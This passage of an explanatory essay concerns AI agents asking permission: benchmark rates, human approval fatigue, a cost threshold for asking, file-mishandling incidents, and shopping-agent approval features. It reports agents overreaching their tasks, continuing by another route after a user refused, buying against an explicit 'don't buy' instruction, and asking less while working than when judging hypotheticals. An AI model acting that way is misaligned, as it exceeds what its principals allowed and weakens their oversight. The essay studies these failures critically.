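The most worrying result was that all ten models asked less often when carrying out tasks with simulated tools than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5 per cent of its judgements but in 4.2 per cent of the tasks, although it could have asked in every task. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw a proposed action and whether the prompt mentioned permission, so the cause is unclear. A developer should still measure how often an agent asks while it is working, because its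 answers about hypothetical actions may make it look more careful than it is.

Written rules helped a great deal. When a policy stated which actions needed permission, the three models that Pochampally tested were right at least 97 per cent of the time. A principal who writes "always ask before buying anything nonrefundable" may get better results than one who leaves the decision to the agent.

The human labels are a weak standard. They came from three computer science students, who all agreed on 79 of the 156 scenarios and had no majority on seven. Pochampally compared each student with the other two and found agreement of between 74 and 80 per cent, so the best model's 73.4 per cent is close to what another student would score. Thirteen of the 24 pairs about irreversibility or how serious a mistake would be also differed in some other way. The scenarios involve no particular principal,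 so the labels record what the three students would allow and don't measure what a given user would want.

### When people stop reading the questions

All the guarantees for agents that ask depend on a mentor who gives a considered answer every time. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7 per cent said they read the requests carefully. A fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time.

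*Approval fatigue* is when people faced with too many requests approve them without much thought. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster. Another worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring".

According to a figure cited by Salerno and colleagues, users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93 per cent of its requests. That alone doesn't prove that they approve out of fatigue, because most of the requests may deserve approval. A better test is to include requests that people ought to refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised a simulated agent that sometimes tried to do more than its task required. Those who reviewed actions one at a time allowed 40.3 per cent of the overreaching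 actions they were shown.

Careless approval changes the cost rule. If people approve a share *r* of the wrong actions they see, asking costs *c* plus an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*rL*, and the threshold becomes

1 − *c*/((1 − *r*)*L*).

For the $50 train ticket, an *r* of 0.4 lowers the threshold from 0.98 to about 0.967. The agent should then ask less often, because a question provides less protection. If people approve everything, asking wastes their time. The better remedy is to ask fewer and clearer questions, which would reduce *r*.

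Some people turn the questions off because answering them is a burden. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed, for example because it showed a command but not the files it would change.

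Even a careful reader may not be able to judge an action from its description alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may be elsewhere in the task. For example, cancelling a hotel booking looks harmless to a traveller who doesn't know that the agent failed to book another.

Standing rules did badly in the overreach experiment. Among its first 94 participants, people who wrote rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who were asked to approve each action. Salerno and colleagues report that the rule-writers chose "ask" for most of their rules, so they still got the prompts they had hoped to avoid. They approved 66.8 per cent of the overreaching actions in those prompts. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 40.3 per cent, because their rules had already settled some of the actions.

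Salerno and colleagues recommend making clear in each request whether the user can reverse the action, and giving stronger warnings when they can't. They also recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. One interviewee turned down several requests, but the agent continued by another route. Similarly, if a traveller rejects an overnight flight, the agent might book a different overnight flight unless it checks whether the traveller was refusing that flight or all overnight flights.

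### Can a predicted yes count as permission?

If people approve requests without reading them, a good prediction might represent their wishes better than their clicks do. The predictor built by Wu and colleagues would have shared 15.2 per cent of the items that people had said never to share, while people approved 40.3 per cent of overreaching actions. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but a click isn't obviously the better guide. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) also predicts that asking for consent to every decision would fail, as website cookie banners did.

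People are often happy with actions they didn't request, too. In one pair of cases from *DelegationBench*, the user asks the agent to move a meeting in one case and only to report calendar conflicts in the other. The agent proposes moving the meeting in both. Across the 12 pairs of this kind, the share of students' votes for acting fell from 80.6 to 52.8 per cent when the user hadn't asked for the action. In 8 of the 12 pairs, most students would still have let the agent go ahead.

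A person can be happy with a result they didn't permit. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a customer telling an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The customer may love the shirt, and a predictor may have correctly forecast that, but the agent has still spent money against an explicit instruction. The customer might have wanted to compare the shirt with others, wait for payday, or make the choice themselves.

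A person can also withdraw permission immediately, whereas a predictor may need several new decisions before it reflects the change. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* notes that the same authorisation may carry different weight from one day to the next. A shop or a bank can also use permission as evidence in a dispute, while a prediction is only the agent's estimate of what its principal would have said. If an agent could authorise itself whenever it was confident, becoming more confident would give it more power, even if it had not become more accurate.

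Reusing permission someone has already given avoids most of these problems. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a system called ConLeash let an agent proceed without asking when an action fell inside limits the user had already approved. This covered 41.9 per cent of the agent's actions. When ConLeash and a language model disagreed about whether to ask, all 16 participants preferred ConLeash's decision, though the group was small and recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn.

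The objections to treating a prediction as permission seem decisive, but prediction still has an important role. Once a principal has authorised a range of actions, the agent can use the approval probability to decide which of them to take without asking. For example, a traveller could write "you may rebook me for up to $200 if you're confident I'd agree". The agent can also stop and ask before taking an authorised action if the probability is low. But it shouldn't take an action its principal hasn't authorised, even if the probability of approval is 99.9 per cent.

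### What current products do

Shopping agents already separate a customer's permission from a prediction of what the customer wants, mostly by asking for approval every time. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for a limited group of subscribers in the United States. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*, the agent shows the customer the merchant, the items, the total cost and the card. The customer then approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint or face scan, which creates a record of what they permitted. OpenAI plans to let customers set rules in advance for spending, product categories and time periods, but the launch didn't include this feature.

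Walmart's Agent Profiles, announced on 21 October 2026, let customers either approve each purchase or allow an agent to buy on its own up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200. Walmart compared this to adding an authorised user to a credit card, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Customers can also delete an agent's profile at any time. On the same day, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet, an agent that can make online purchases with the user's approval.

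Requiring a fingerprint makes it harder for someone else to approve a purchase, but it doesn't show that the customer read the details. Approval fatigue may be less of a problem for someone who buys three things a week than for a programmer who sees hundreds of requests in a session. It could get worse for shoppers if they use agents for all their routine purchases.

Technical records can help settle disputes afterwards. Luitel explains that Google's Agent Payments Protocol can document the limits a user approved and the information each company received, but it doesn't determine who pays when an agent exceeds those limits. A login from weeks ago may also still be valid, so an agent told only to search today could check out. Luitel therefore recommends that the shop check the limits for the specific task before accepting the payment.

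A spending limit caps how much the agent can lose, but the agent can still buy things the person doesn't want within that limit. A check against past decisions could help because the agent can apply the cost rule to each of these purchases.
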